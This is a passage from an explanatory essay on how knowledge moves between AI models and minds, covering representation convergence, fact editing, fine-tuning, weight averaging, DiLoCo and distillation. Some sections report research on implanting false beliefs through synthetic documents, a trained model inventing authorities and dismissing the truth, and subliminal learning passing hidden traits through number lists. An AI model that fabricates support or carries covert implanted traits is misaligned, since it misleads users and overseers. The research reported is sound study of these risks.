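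Other critics asked exactly what the models have in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected the similarity scores for matches that appear by chance in large networks and for the effect of reporting the best-matching pair of layers. After these corrections, the evidence that models are becoming more alike in overall structure largely disappeared, but the similarity in near neighbours remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues for distinguishing shared relationships from shared distances. For example, in two towns with matching houses and shops, the same shop can be nearest to each house even if one town is much more spread out on its western side.

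Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute much of the conflict to how strict each test is. Agreement on every distance guarantees agreement on neighbours, but the reverse isn't true. If three objects lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 from an apple in one model and 1, 4 and 9 in another, both models rank them in the same order, but no rotation or change of scale will make the codes match. Shi and colleagues also found problems with the critics' methods. In one family of language models, the chance correction turned a strong positive relationship between model size and agreement (0.68) into a strong negative one (−0.85), and they could predict the drop from features of the individual models, without comparing any pair. The fall that Koepke and colleagues observed also comes at least partly from looking at much finer differences in the larger collection. Shi and colleagues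 therefore treat convergence on overall structure as an open question.

Partial convergence is enough for some translation, though. If two models shared only a map of broad categories, one could still transmit to the other that a picture shows a car. Transmitting the car's make and pose would need a closer match, or a translator that has learned those details separately.

### Translating without a dictionary

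All these translators start from examples that both models have processed. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues introduced vec2vec, a method that needs no shared examples. It translates *text embeddings*, the lists of numbers that some models produce to summarise a passage. Its input is a large collection of embeddings from one model and another collection from a second model, with no labels showing which of them, if any, come from the same passage.

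The method trains a translator to meet two main conditions. As a group, the translated embeddings must resemble real embeddings from the second model, and translating an embedding into the second model's space and back must roughly recover the original. This resembles breaking a simple cipher by counting letters. The codebreaker doesn't know what any symbol means, but the most common one probably stands for "e", and the overall pattern narrows down the rest.

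For the best pairs of models, the translations had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the embeddings that the second model would have produced. Embeddings that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. The models had different designs and training data, and such a close match would be impossible if their codes had nothing in common. Other researchers found in 2026 that a simple rotation or reflection could translate between separately trained models that handle both pictures and text.

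Koepke and colleagues warn that results like these come from restricted settings and may not scale to the variety of real pictures and text. An embedding is also only a summary, so the receiver of a translated embedding learns what a passage was about but not how to write it.

### People's brains under a common scheme

Human brains differ at least as much as separately trained networks, since no neuron in one person's brain has an exact counterpart in another's. Neuroscientists have still compared them using a similar method called *hyperalignment*, which James Haxby and colleagues introduced in 2011. People watch the same film in a brain scanner, and a program then rotates each person's patterns of activity until they match everyone else's as closely as possible, much like the quarter-turn for the apple.

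Haxby's team worked out the rotations from brain responses to one half of *Raiders of the Lost Ark* and tested them on the other half. By matching a person's responses only to other people's, they could identify which 18-second segment that person was watching with about 70 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was about 32 per cent when they lined up the brains by anatomy alone. Much of the apparent difference between people was therefore in where, and in what combination, similar information appeared.

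Alignment can also greatly reduce the scanning time a brain decoder needs. Jerry Tang and Alexander Huth built a decoder that produces a rough paraphrase of a story from the listener's brain activity, but it needed about 16 hours of scans from each person. In 2025 they reported that they could adapt a decoder trained on other people to a new person with about an hour of scans, even if that person only watched silent films. The decoder still recovers the gist, not the exact words.

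Scanners can't show how deep the similarity goes. Each point in a scan averages over a huge number of neurons, and each image takes a second or more, so two brains could look alike at this scale and differ in almost every detail. The participants had also grown up with similar bodies and, mostly, a common language. The findings are encouraging for the idea that Churchland's linked strangers could share broad meanings, but they provide little evidence about whether the strangers could share a surgeon's feel for the tension on a suture.

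### Does the same structure mean the same thing?

Some philosophers doubt that two codes must mean the same thing just because they match well. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", since one never appears without the other. Quine argued that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers would ever say and still contradict each other, and that no further fact would make one of them correct.

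Translation without a dictionary can run into a mathematical version of this problem. If a code had four concepts at the corners of a square, a second code with the same shape would fit onto it in eight ways, counting rotations and reflections, and the distances alone wouldn't favour any of them. Real codes are lopsided enough that one fit is usually much better than the others, and a few shared examples can break a tie. To work together, two systems need only a translation that works, even if Quine is right that examples can't establish a single correct one, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts.

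Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a related objection to Churchland's view that a concept is a position in a space whose dimensions are the activity levels of neurons. In *Holism* (1992), they pointed out that the spaces in two people's brains don't have the same dimensions. To say that a position in one brain corresponds to a position in another, Churchland would first have to know which dimensions match, and that seemed to assume the sameness of meaning he was trying to explain.

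Churchland answered in 1998 that the relations between positions matter, whatever the dimensions are. He relied on experiments by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, in which networks learned to classify colours from differently coded inputs. The networks arranged the colours in similar ways, even when they had different numbers of hidden units. Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of Disagreement*, take much the same view of people. What looks red to one person might look green to another without hindering communication, as long as both found red more similar to purple than to green.

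Fodor and Lepore were not persuaded, and structure alone indeed doesn't determine what a code represents. Twelve hours on a clock face and twelve evenly spaced colours on a wheel have identical relationships, but three o'clock doesn't mean yellow. A code represents colours instead of hours because of its connection to the world, through eyes, cameras or other people's words. Stitching and hyperalignment get this connection from shared examples. vec2vec gets it less directly, because both models learned from text that people wrote about the same world.

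Agreement in what people say can also hide different internal models. Oktar and colleagues give the example of early astronomers, some of whom put the Earth at the centre of the universe and others the Sun. Both groups predicted nearly the same positions for the planets. Both took the unchanging size of the stars as confirmation, one because the stars circled the Earth at a constant distance and the other because the stars were too far away for the Earth's movement to matter. Even a perfect exchange of observations about the stars would not have changed either side's model. They needed observations that their models predicted differently, such as the phases of Venus.

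### A cost that comes back

Translation between systems that have learned about the same things seems much more likely to require extra work than to be impossible in principle. Yudkowsky was right that systems that learn separately develop different internal languages, but these have turned out to be easier to translate than he expected. The translation often starts from shared examples, as he suggested.

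If every pair of models had its own translator, a thousand models would need almost 500,000 translators. They would need only a thousand if each model learned to convert to and from a common code, as in vec2vec. Retraining a model may change its code, though, and then its translator would need updating too. People avoid most of this work by keeping the same language for life, but they have to put everything they communicate into that language.

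Easy translation also weakens one of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a single AI to pull ahead. But a company can still keep its weights and internal states secret, however easy they would be to translate. Hanson listed information leaks among the factors that keep competitors close together, and legal barriers to sharing among those that let the gaps between them grow.

A translator also can't convey distinctions that the receiver doesn't make. Suppose a medical model distinguishes 50 equally common kinds of skin mark, and a general model sorts them into five groups of ten. Translating a diagnosis into the general model's code loses log₂10, or about 3.3, bits. To receive the full diagnosis, the general model would have to learn to tell apart the marks within each group.

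## Can a piece of knowledge simply be inserted into a mind?

Suppose a surgeon could write sentences into a person's brain, in whatever code the brain uses. In *Brain Writing and Mind Reading*, Daniel Dennett (1975) argued that this would not be enough to give the person a new belief.

In the version of the essay in Dennett's *Brainstorms* (1981), a surgeon writes the sentence "I have an older brother living in Cleveland" into the brain of Tom, an only child. When a friend in a bar asks Tom if he has any siblings, Tom mentions the brother, and the friend asks for the brother's name. If Tom can still reason properly, he realises that he has no brother, and the supposed belief vanishes. If the surgery has damaged his reasoning, he may insist that he is an only child with an older brother. Dennett thinks that in neither case does Tom believe he has a brother. To succeed, the surgeon would also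 have to write in a name, some childhood memories and an indefinite number of other beliefs that fit with them.

The belief about the brother is a hard case because it contradicts so much of what Tom knows. But even a sentence that contradicts nothing a person knows can stay in memory without becoming a belief. Dennett remembered a line from Chekhov's *Three Sisters* saying that Balzac was married in Berditchev. He would have repeated it for a thousand dollars, but he didn't count it among his beliefs.

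People also know far too much to store it all as sentences. Nearly everyone knows that salt isn't green and that a grain of it is smaller than an elephant. The brain presumably works out such things from a smaller store when it needs them. Dennett points out that the machinery for doing this can't consist only of stored sentences, because other machinery would then have to decide which sentences to use. A surgeon who only added sentences would leave that machinery unchanged.

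Joan Straumanis suggested to Dennett that Tom's brain might finish the surgeon's work by unconsciously inventing beliefs that protect the new one, much as an oyster coats a piece of grit to make a pearl. In a later video, *How Does the Brain Store Beliefs?*, Dennett imagines that the patient invents a brother called Alfonso who drives a taxi. A short message could then produce a whole system of beliefs, but the patient would have made up the details.

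### How many other beliefs does a belief need?

Dennett calls his position holism. Ned Block, in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, defines it as the doctrine that a belief's content depends on its place in a whole web of beliefs. Taken strictly, this seems too strong. No two people have the same web, so nobody could ever pass on exactly the same belief, even by talking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) lists a similar problem, that holism seems to conflict with the intuition that people largely share the meanings of words.

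Block describes two alternatives to holism about content. Under *molecularism*, a belief's content depends on only a small part of the web, so having the concept of chasing might require only the concepts of trying and catching. Under *atomism*, content doesn't depend on the web at all. Either would make the surgeon's task look easier, but Tom's new sentence would still contradict his memories, so the argument about him doesn't depend entirely on holism.

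A different reply is that people don't keep their beliefs consistent anyway. Bendaña and Mandelbaum, in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, argue that people store beliefs in separate fragments and normally update one fragment at a time. They cite experiments in which a dog learns in one place that a bell means food and unlearns this in another, but salivates at the bell again when it returns to the first place. The philosopher David Lewis noticed that his beliefs about the directions of streets and railways in Princeton were inconsistent. Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, doubts that describing beliefs as fragmented makes theories of belief more accurate or explanatory.

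If Bendaña and Mandelbaum are right, a new belief could survive without the rest of the mind adjusting to it. But Tom might then believe he has a brother when he is at the bar and forget it at a family reunion, so he would have absorbed the belief fairly poorly.

### Editing one fact in a language model

Researchers can try Dennett's surgery on language models. In these experiments, a model "believes" a fact if it behaves as though the fact were true.

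Direct editing methods find the weights that link a subject to one of its attributes and change them. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a layer represents each kind of cake by two numbers, multiplies them by weights of 350 and 150, and adds the results to get an oven temperature. A sponge cake is (1, 0), which gives 350°F. A muffin is (0.8, 0.6), which gives 280 + 90 = 370°F. To insert the false claim that sponge cakes bake at 450°F, an engineer could raise the first weight to 450. This would also raise the muffin's temperature to 450°F, because its representation overlaps with the sponge cake's. Lowering the second weight by about 133 would return the muffin to 370°F and leave the sponge cake at 450°F.

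Whether the muffin should have changed depends on why the sponge cake did, and the edit doesn't include a reason. The edit also doesn't change what the model has learned elsewhere about how quickly ovens wear out. Researchers use the term *ripple effects* for both the consequences an edit should have and the side effects it shouldn't.

Early results were poor. RippleEdits, a benchmark of 5,000 edits, tests whether models update related facts and leave unrelated ones alone. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), methods that changed the weights scored below 50 per cent, and putting the new fact in the prompt worked better.

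Editing was still unreliable in 2026. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested 100 edits from the RippleEdits benchmark on several models. Even when an edit took hold, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 scored only 41 to 65 per cent on other facts about the same subject that should not have changed. These scores come from different subsets of the edits, some as small as 18, so they are a poor basis for ranking the models. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) found that overlap between a model's representations of two facts helps predict where an edit will spill over, as it did with the muffin.

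Deleting knowledge has similar side effects. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods of making a model forget dangerous biology. All of them also reduced accuracy on related topics, especially the closest ones. The pattern was nearly identical across four models but differed between methods, which suggests that much of the damage comes from the method.

### Forty thousand documents for one fact

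*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) came closer to Dennett's recipe. The researchers began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which a false fact was true. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles and academic papers. The researchers *fine-tuned* Llama 3.3 on these documents, meaning they trained the finished model further. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages because otherwise the model tended to bring up the new fact in unrelated conversations.

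If each document is 500 words long, which is only a guess, the 40,000 documents contain 20 million words about one false fact. Slocum and colleagues compared fine-tuning on such documents with direct editing of the model and with a persuasive prompt, using 24 false facts. One was that cakes bake at 450°F, and they tested whether the model applied it in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Direct editing did badly. Prompting and fine-tuning both led the model to apply most of the facts, even in tasks several steps removed from the original claim.

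Prompting did much worse than fine-tuning when researchers challenged the model. The prompted model often abandoned the false fact when it was told to answer from first principles or when a second model pointed out contradictions, while the fine-tuned model usually maintained it. But fine-tuning was less reliable for facts that contradicted basic science. A model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, yet could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. This resembles the inconsistency that Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe in people.

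Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, instead trained a model to accept facts from its prompt. They used documents about false facts, with the relevant fact at the top of each document, then tested the model with a false fact it had never seen. Before this training, the model acted on such a fact, without mentioning that it came from the prompt, in 9 per cent of answers to simple questions. This rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. The trained model sometimes made up supporting authorities and dismissed the truth as outdated.

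This isn't uptake as defined earlier, because the new fact stays in the prompt. The model also gave the fact up more easily when challenged than models fine-tuned on that fact alone. But the single-fact models lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, although their scores on standard tests hardly changed. The model trained on thousands of facts kept most of this ability. So a lot of general preparation can reduce the message for each new fact from thousands of documents to a sentence, with less damage to the receiver.

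### Facts that work in only one direction

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned on "B's mother is A" could not answer "Who is A's son?" They called this failure the *reversal curse*.

Ordinary training explains much of this. A model that reads from left to right practises predicting B after seeing A, but never A after seeing B, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) describes. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that in a simplified model, forward and reverse facts would occupy separate blocks of weights, and forward training leaves the reverse block at zero. People have a milder version of the problem. For example, few can recite the alphabet backwards as quickly as forwards.

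The same models can reverse facts that are in their context. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning with in-context learning, using descriptions of fictional celebrities. A Gemini model scored close to zero on the reversed questions after fine-tuning, but got nearly all of them right when it had the whole training set in its context instead. The researchers then had a model write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from the training facts, and added these to the training data. With these additions, fine-tuning worked about as well as context. This needed more computation before fine-tuning, but no new facts from outside.

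Lampinen and colleagues also invented a hierarchy of nonsense categories that mirrored real ones such as dogs, mammals and warm-blooded animals. Ordinary fine-tuning produced some correct reversals, perhaps because the model could also infer the answer from related facts. Related knowledge can therefore make a new fact easier to learn. But when the training data stated only which broader category a category belonged to, its other properties remained hard to infer, even with all the training data in context.

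By 2026 several training methods could reduce the reversal curse, mostly by hiding words anywhere in a sentence and training the model to fill them in. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that this works only if the training makes the model predict both names. Even then, the model seemed to answer correctly because it had learned and stored the fact twice, once for each direction. There was little sign of a single concept that works in both directions.

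A model can also learn a fact and be unable to retrieve it in a slightly different format. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, first trained two copies of a small model on invented capitals. One copy saw each fact in five formats, such as a question or a short dialogue, and the other saw only plain statements. Both then received identical training on 1,000 new capitals, all as statements:

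| Prompt for a new capital | Copy that had seen only statements | Copy that had seen five formats |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% correct | 99.7% correct |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0% correct | 97.7% correct |

Neither copy had seen the second prompt before. Giving the first copy four times as much training on the new capitals didn't help. But it got 96 per cent right when the researchers replaced its hidden state just before the answer with one from the successful prompt. The first copy had the facts but couldn't reach them from the second prompt. Earlier practice on currencies instead of capitals also fixed most of the problem, and even practice on wrong capitals helped a lot. This fits Dennett's point that a store of facts needs machinery to use it, and here the machinery also worked on new facts.

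### From a document to a weight change in under a second

Putting a document in a model's context requires no training, but it takes up memory, and the model loses access to the document once the context is cleared. *Context distillation* trains the model to retain what the document says. One copy of the model answers questions with the document in its context, and a training program adjusts the weights of a second copy, which doesn't have the document, until its answers match those of the first.

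This is slow, because every document needs its own questions and training. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a second network to predict the weight changes directly. Its output is a *LoRA*, a compact weight change stored as two thin grids of numbers that multiply to make a large one. A full change to a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights has about 17 million entries, while two 8 by 4,096 grids have only 65,536 in total.

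They tested the method on a model with about 2 billion weights, using questions that require combining facts from a long document. A score of 100 per cent would match the same model with the document in its context:

| Method | Relative score | Time per document | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question itself | 90% | 40 seconds | 7.8 GB |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 86% | 0.2 seconds | 11.5 GB |
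| Distillation on 25 generated questions | 75% | 465 seconds | 59.9 GB |
| Distillation on 5 generated questions | 70% | 73 seconds | 79.4 GB |

The first row is an upper limit, because in practice nobody knows the question in advance. Charakorn and colleagues expect ordinary distillation to outperform Doc-to-LoRA if given hundreds or thousands of questions, though it would take much longer. The 0.2 seconds excludes the time spent training the second network on millions of examples. The researchers also suggest that the changed model may treat every later question as though it were about the document.

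In another test, the second network used input from a model that could process pictures to produce weight changes for a model that had only handled text. The text model then sorted photographs into ten categories with 75 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. This combines translation and uptake in a single step. The amount of knowledge is small, though, since naming one of ten categories conveys at most 3.3 bits.

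Other methods leave the weights unchanged and train a small KV cache to stand in for a document. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) had the model generate practice conversations about a collection of text and trained the cache on them. With this cache, the model performed as well as it did with the text in context, while using 38.6 times less memory. A model can load the cache whenever it needs the text, but it has that knowledge only while the cache is loaded.

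A model that kept learning this way would soon have thousands of separate LoRAs. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that LoRAs from Doc-to-LoRA and a similar system overlap much more across documents than those from ordinary fine-tuning. Combining the numbers from which the second network makes each LoRA worked better than combining the finished LoRAs. Merging whole models can also cause interference. These tests mostly check whether a model can answer questions about its documents. They don't show whether it has revised the rest of what it knows, which is the harder part of giving Tom the belief that he has a brother.

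### Why the same lesson costs some learners more

A branch of learning theory measures how much teaching a concept requires by counting examples. A *teaching set* for a concept is a set of labelled examples that fits that concept and no other that the learner considers possible. *A Labelled Sample Compression Scheme* (2022) defines a concept's *teaching dimension* as the size of its smallest teaching set. The teaching dimension of a class of concepts is the largest teaching dimension of any concept in the class.

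Suppose a learner has to find out which, if any, of 100 kinds of mushroom is poisonous, and knows that at most one is. If the death cap is poisonous, a teacher needs only one example, a death cap labeled "poisonous". If none is poisonous, the teacher has to show all 100 labeled "safe", because any kind left out might be the poisonous one. The teaching dimension of the class, which is the number of examples needed in the hardest case, is therefore 100.

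A learner who knows that the teacher always picks the most useful example needs only one example in every case. If the teacher shows a safe mushroom, the learner can reason that the teacher would have shown a poisonous one if there were any, so all 100 must be safe. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) uses the same kind of class to introduce the recursive teaching dimension, a measure that allows for this reasoning and equals 1 here.

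There are 101 possibilities, so a sender could also identify the right one with about 6.7 bits if the receiver understood the code. Teaching the same knowledge can take one example or 100, depending on how the learner interprets the examples. The number also depends on the teacher's goal. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) calculates the minimum number of examples for three standard learning algorithms, and distinguishes between teaching a learner the exact weights and teaching it only to make the same decisions.

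Teaching dimension assumes that the learner immediately rules out every hypothesis that conflicts with an example. A language model in training doesn't do this, because each example only slightly changes its weights. It may therefore need to see many versions of a fact that a perfect reasoner could learn from one.

### What a better learner would still have to do

Much of the difficulty of inserting knowledge seems to come from present learning methods. Lampinen and colleagues' model could reverse facts in its context but not facts it had learned through fine-tuning, so the limit came from how training stored them. Jang and colleagues and Charakorn and colleagues also suggest that a well-prepared receiver can absorb compatible facts with little computation. The preparation itself takes a lot of computation, but it happens once and can help with everything the receiver learns later.

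Facts that conflict with existing knowledge will probably remain harder to insert than facts that don't. *Holism Without Tears* connects this to the *frame problem* in AI, the difficulty of deciding which stored facts a new one might affect. If almost any fact can affect any other, no limit set in advance on which facts to check will always be right. A system can work out the consequences when a fact arrives, wait until a question makes them relevant, or leave some contradictions in place. Waiting saves work on consequences that never matter, but the system then has to notice when one does.

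Copying a whole set of weights avoids the need to work out how new knowledge affects what the receiver already knows, but only by replacing what it knew. A sender could work out many of the consequences and include them, as Lampinen and colleagues did with their extra training data, but it may not know what else the receiver has learned. If one medical AI system told another that a drug was unsafe for people with kidney disease, the second might have to revise treatment plans that the first had never seen.

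## What can copies of one AI model share that people cannot?

Copies of one AI model avoid much of this difficulty because they start with the same weights. If training one copy produces a useful change to its weights, the others can make the same change. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks this makes digital computation better than brains. He told Jon Stewart in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post that he came to this view at the beginning of 2023, partly through his work on analog neural networks.

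### Knowledge that fits only one brain

Two digital computers can run the same weights and get the same results, but this requires precisely made chips and a lot of power. *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Hinton, 2022) considers an alternative in which a network learns to exploit the quirks of one particular piece of cheap analog hardware. Because analog components vary, the network's weights would be useless on any other piece, and its knowledge would disappear when the hardware failed. Hinton calls this *mortal computation*. In return, a network with a trillion weights might run on a few watts. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023), which builds on Hinton's method, describes the same trade-off, in which engineers could no longer copy a program to millions of machines but might save a great deal of energy.

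Brains are mortal computers because each person's connection strengths suit that person's own neurons, so a complete list of them would not help anyone else. Hinton told the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, "When you die, all your knowledge dies with you," in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). A teacher can pass on knowledge only by speaking or acting and having the pupil imitate the result. Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process" in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*. He estimates that a sentence carries roughly 100 bits, according to Stellar Moments, an unofficial collection of notes on his talks. Zheng and Meister's count also gives 100 bits for a sentence of 20 words.

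Copies of an AI model can each study different data and then average the changes to their weights. In June 2026, Hinton said that copies with a trillion connections would exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" this way (CEOInterviews, *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*). He compares the copies to a thousand students who take one course each and all end up knowing all thousand (Stellar Moments). His estimates of their advantage over people range from millions of times (University of Bristol, *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*) to billions.

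### Three copies and three taxi rides

Suppose a model estimates taxi fares. It multiplies the distance in kilometres by one weight and the waiting time in minutes by another, then adds the results. The true rates are 3 per kilometre and 1 per minute, but both weights start at 2. Three copies of the model each see a different ride:

| Copy | Ride | True fare | Estimate | Gradient for distance | Gradient for waiting |
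|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 km, no waiting | 9 | 6 | −18 | 0 |
| B | 3 minutes' waiting, no distance | 3 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| C | 1 km, 1 minute's waiting | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | | −6 | 6 |

Each gradient entry is twice the error times the input, so copy A's entry for distance is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. With a learning rate of 0.1, every copy raises its distance weight from 2 to 2.6 and lowers its waiting weight from 2 to 1.4. Copy A's own data included no waiting, but its estimate for a three-minute wait falls from 6 to 4.2, closer to the true fare of 3. Copy C's estimate for its own ride is still exactly right.

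A single machine that processed all three rides together would take the same step, because the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average error:

[∇L₁(w) + ∇L₂(w) + ∇L₃(w)] / 3 = ∇{[L₁(w) + L₂(w) + L₃(w)] / 3}

Here w stands for the weights, and L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the squared errors on the three rides. Averaging gradients therefore gives the same result as training on all the data in one place, as long as every copy has the same w. If spreading out the work took no extra time, 10,000 copies could do in three months what would take one copy 2,500 years. Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

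But these copies combine their gradients after every step, before any of them has learned much on its own, so they are more like parts of one learner than like his thousand students. The students would correspond to copies that trained separately for months and then combined what they knew.

Most of Hinton's trillion bits are also not new information. If a copy calculates its gradient from a million tokens of text, the data-processing inequality implies that the gradient can't give the other copies more new information than the text contains, which is at most about 17 million bits. Sharing the gradient, like sharing a file of weights, mainly saves the other copies from repeating the calculation.

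### How far copies can drift apart

Averaging is no longer exact once the copies have trained separately. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, one after the other, and both start at 1. Two copies learn to multiply by the same target, but one does it by raising the first weight and the other by raising the second:

| Target | Copy A's weights | Copy B's weights | Averaged weights | The average multiplies by |
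|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 and 1 | 1 and 1.1 | 1.05 and 1.05 | 1.1025 |
| 2 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 10 and 1 | 1 and 10 | 5.5 and 5.5 | 30.25 |

Both copies are right in every row. Their average is almost right when they have moved only a little, but it becomes useless when they have moved far. The average can fail even when the copies' hidden units are in the same order, so reordering the units would not always fix it.

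In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2017), McMahan, Moore and colleagues trained pairs of networks to read handwritten digits, with each network in a pair learning from a different set of 600 images, and then averaged the two networks' weights. When both networks had started from the same random weights, the averaged network had a lower error on the full collection of images than either original network, but when they had started from different random weights, it did much worse than both.

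Copies that start from the same random weights may become too different to average if they train for longer. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) tested this by copying image networks at various points in training, then training the copies on the same data in different random orders. Except for the simplest network, copies made at the very start could not be averaged without losing accuracy. Copies made later could be averaged with little or no loss, from about 3 per cent of the way through training for a small network and about 20 per cent for a larger one. Early training therefore seems to settle which of many equivalent solutions a network reaches, and copies that share this stage can then learn separately for much longer and still be averaged.

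### Adding skills together

The variants of most large models share a long training history, because developers train one base model and then fine-tune copies of it. *Model Soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) averaged the weights of copies fine-tuned on the same task with different settings. The averaged model was often more accurate than the best single copy.

Combining different skills is harder. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtracted a base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned copy and called the difference a *task vector*. They then added several task vectors to the base model:

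new weights = base weights + λ × (task vector 1 + task vector 2 + …)

The number λ sets the size of the combined change. For image models, adding two task vectors kept about 99 per cent of the accuracy of the separate specialists, and adding eight kept about 91 per cent. Subtracting a task vector can largely remove a behaviour. When the researchers trained a copy of GPT-2 on toxic text and subtracted its task vector from the original model, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent.

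Combining eight skills in one model works less well than combining two, partly because the changes to the weights conflict. If fine-tuning on legal documents raises a weight by 0.4 and fine-tuning on recipes lowers it by 0.4, the sum is zero and both skills may suffer. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) discards the smallest changes, picks the direction with the larger total for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. This usually gives a better model than simple addition, but it loses whatever the changes in the other direction contributed.

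Averaging also weakens what only a few copies have learned. If only one copy in a thousand has learned a fact, a plain average keeps a thousandth of the change that stored it. Adding all thousand copies' changes at full strength would keep the fact, but might move the model so far from its starting point that it stopped working. Each student in Hinton's group of a thousand might therefore learn the others' courses only weakly.

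### Synchronising every few hundred steps

Developers can avoid most of this drift by letting copies train alone only briefly. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind introduced a method called *DiLoCo*, which gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and its own share of the data. The groups train separately for H steps, work out how far their weights have moved, and average those movements. For M groups, the average is:

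Δ = (1/M) × Σ (weights at the last synchronisation − group's weights now)

Every group then returns to the weights from the last synchronisation and takes one large step based on Δ. If the step simply follows Δ, the result is plain weight averaging. DiLoCo gives the step momentum, so movements that recur across synchronisations accumulate, which produces a much better model than plain averaging.

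Synchronising every H steps, instead of after every step, cuts total traffic by a factor of H. Sending a model's trillion weights at 16 bits each over a link of 100 billion bits per second takes 160 seconds. If each training step took 5 seconds, chips that synchronised after every step would spend 97 per cent of their time waiting. Synchronising every 500 steps would add only about 6 per cent to the training time. In the original experiments, eight groups that synchronised every 500 steps matched the quality of ordinary training. They began with a partly trained model, although starting from random weights worked nearly as well.

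The method also works outside a single company's data centres. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a model with 10 billion weights on machines on three continents.

DiLoCo's successors mostly try to reduce waiting. Streaming DiLoCo sends different parts of the model at different times, which lowers both peak and total traffic, and the chips can keep training while the data is in transit. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) also lets each group of chips run at its own speed. A central program combines updates from whichever groups are ready, giving more weight to those that have processed more data. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, a single synchronised system spent 40 per cent of its time on useful work, compared with 86 per cent for sixteen decoupled groups. In actual training runs on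 far fewer chips, the models did about as well as conventionally trained ones on text and image tasks.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) no longer requires all the groups to match exactly after each synchronisation, only to stay close to one another. The chips waste less time, and the models are about as good as those trained with DiLoCo. But training can become unstable if the groups drift too far apart.

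DiLoCo is closer than ordinary training to Hinton's group of students, since each copy learns by itself for hundreds of steps. But a run may last for tens of thousands of steps or more, and the copies have to return to common weights every 500.

### Teaching a model with a different history

Models without a common starting point can still learn from each other through distillation. The student imitates only the teacher's outputs, so the two can have different designs. Hinton has suggested distillation as the way to pass knowledge from one mortal computer to another.

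A student model can learn much more from a teacher model's probabilities than from its answers. If the teacher sorts pictures into 1,024 categories, naming one category conveys at most 10 bits. The full list of probabilities contains 1,023 independent numbers, because all 1,024 must add up to 1. For a picture of a husky, the list might give wolf a probability of 5 per cent and teapot almost none. From this, the student can learn that huskies look more like wolves than like teapots.

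Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, showed how much a student can learn from such hints. They trained a small network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher, on handwritten digits, but removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student could learn about 3s only from the probability the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. After the researchers adjusted one number that made the student answer "3" too rarely, the student recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test.

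A surgeon can't give a resident anything like this list of probabilities. The resident sees the cut the surgeon makes and perhaps hears a few words about the alternatives. Distillation therefore conveys more information per example than ordinary teaching, but the student model still has to adjust its weights gradually over many examples. When it learns from the teacher's text alone, it usually gets only the tokens the teacher picked, without the probabilities.

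### A preference hidden in numbers

Imitation can also pass on traits that don't appear in the examples. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a language model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the outputs that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on them. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent.

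The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different model families. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could pass preferences to each other, apparently because OpenAI had trained them from the same starting weights.

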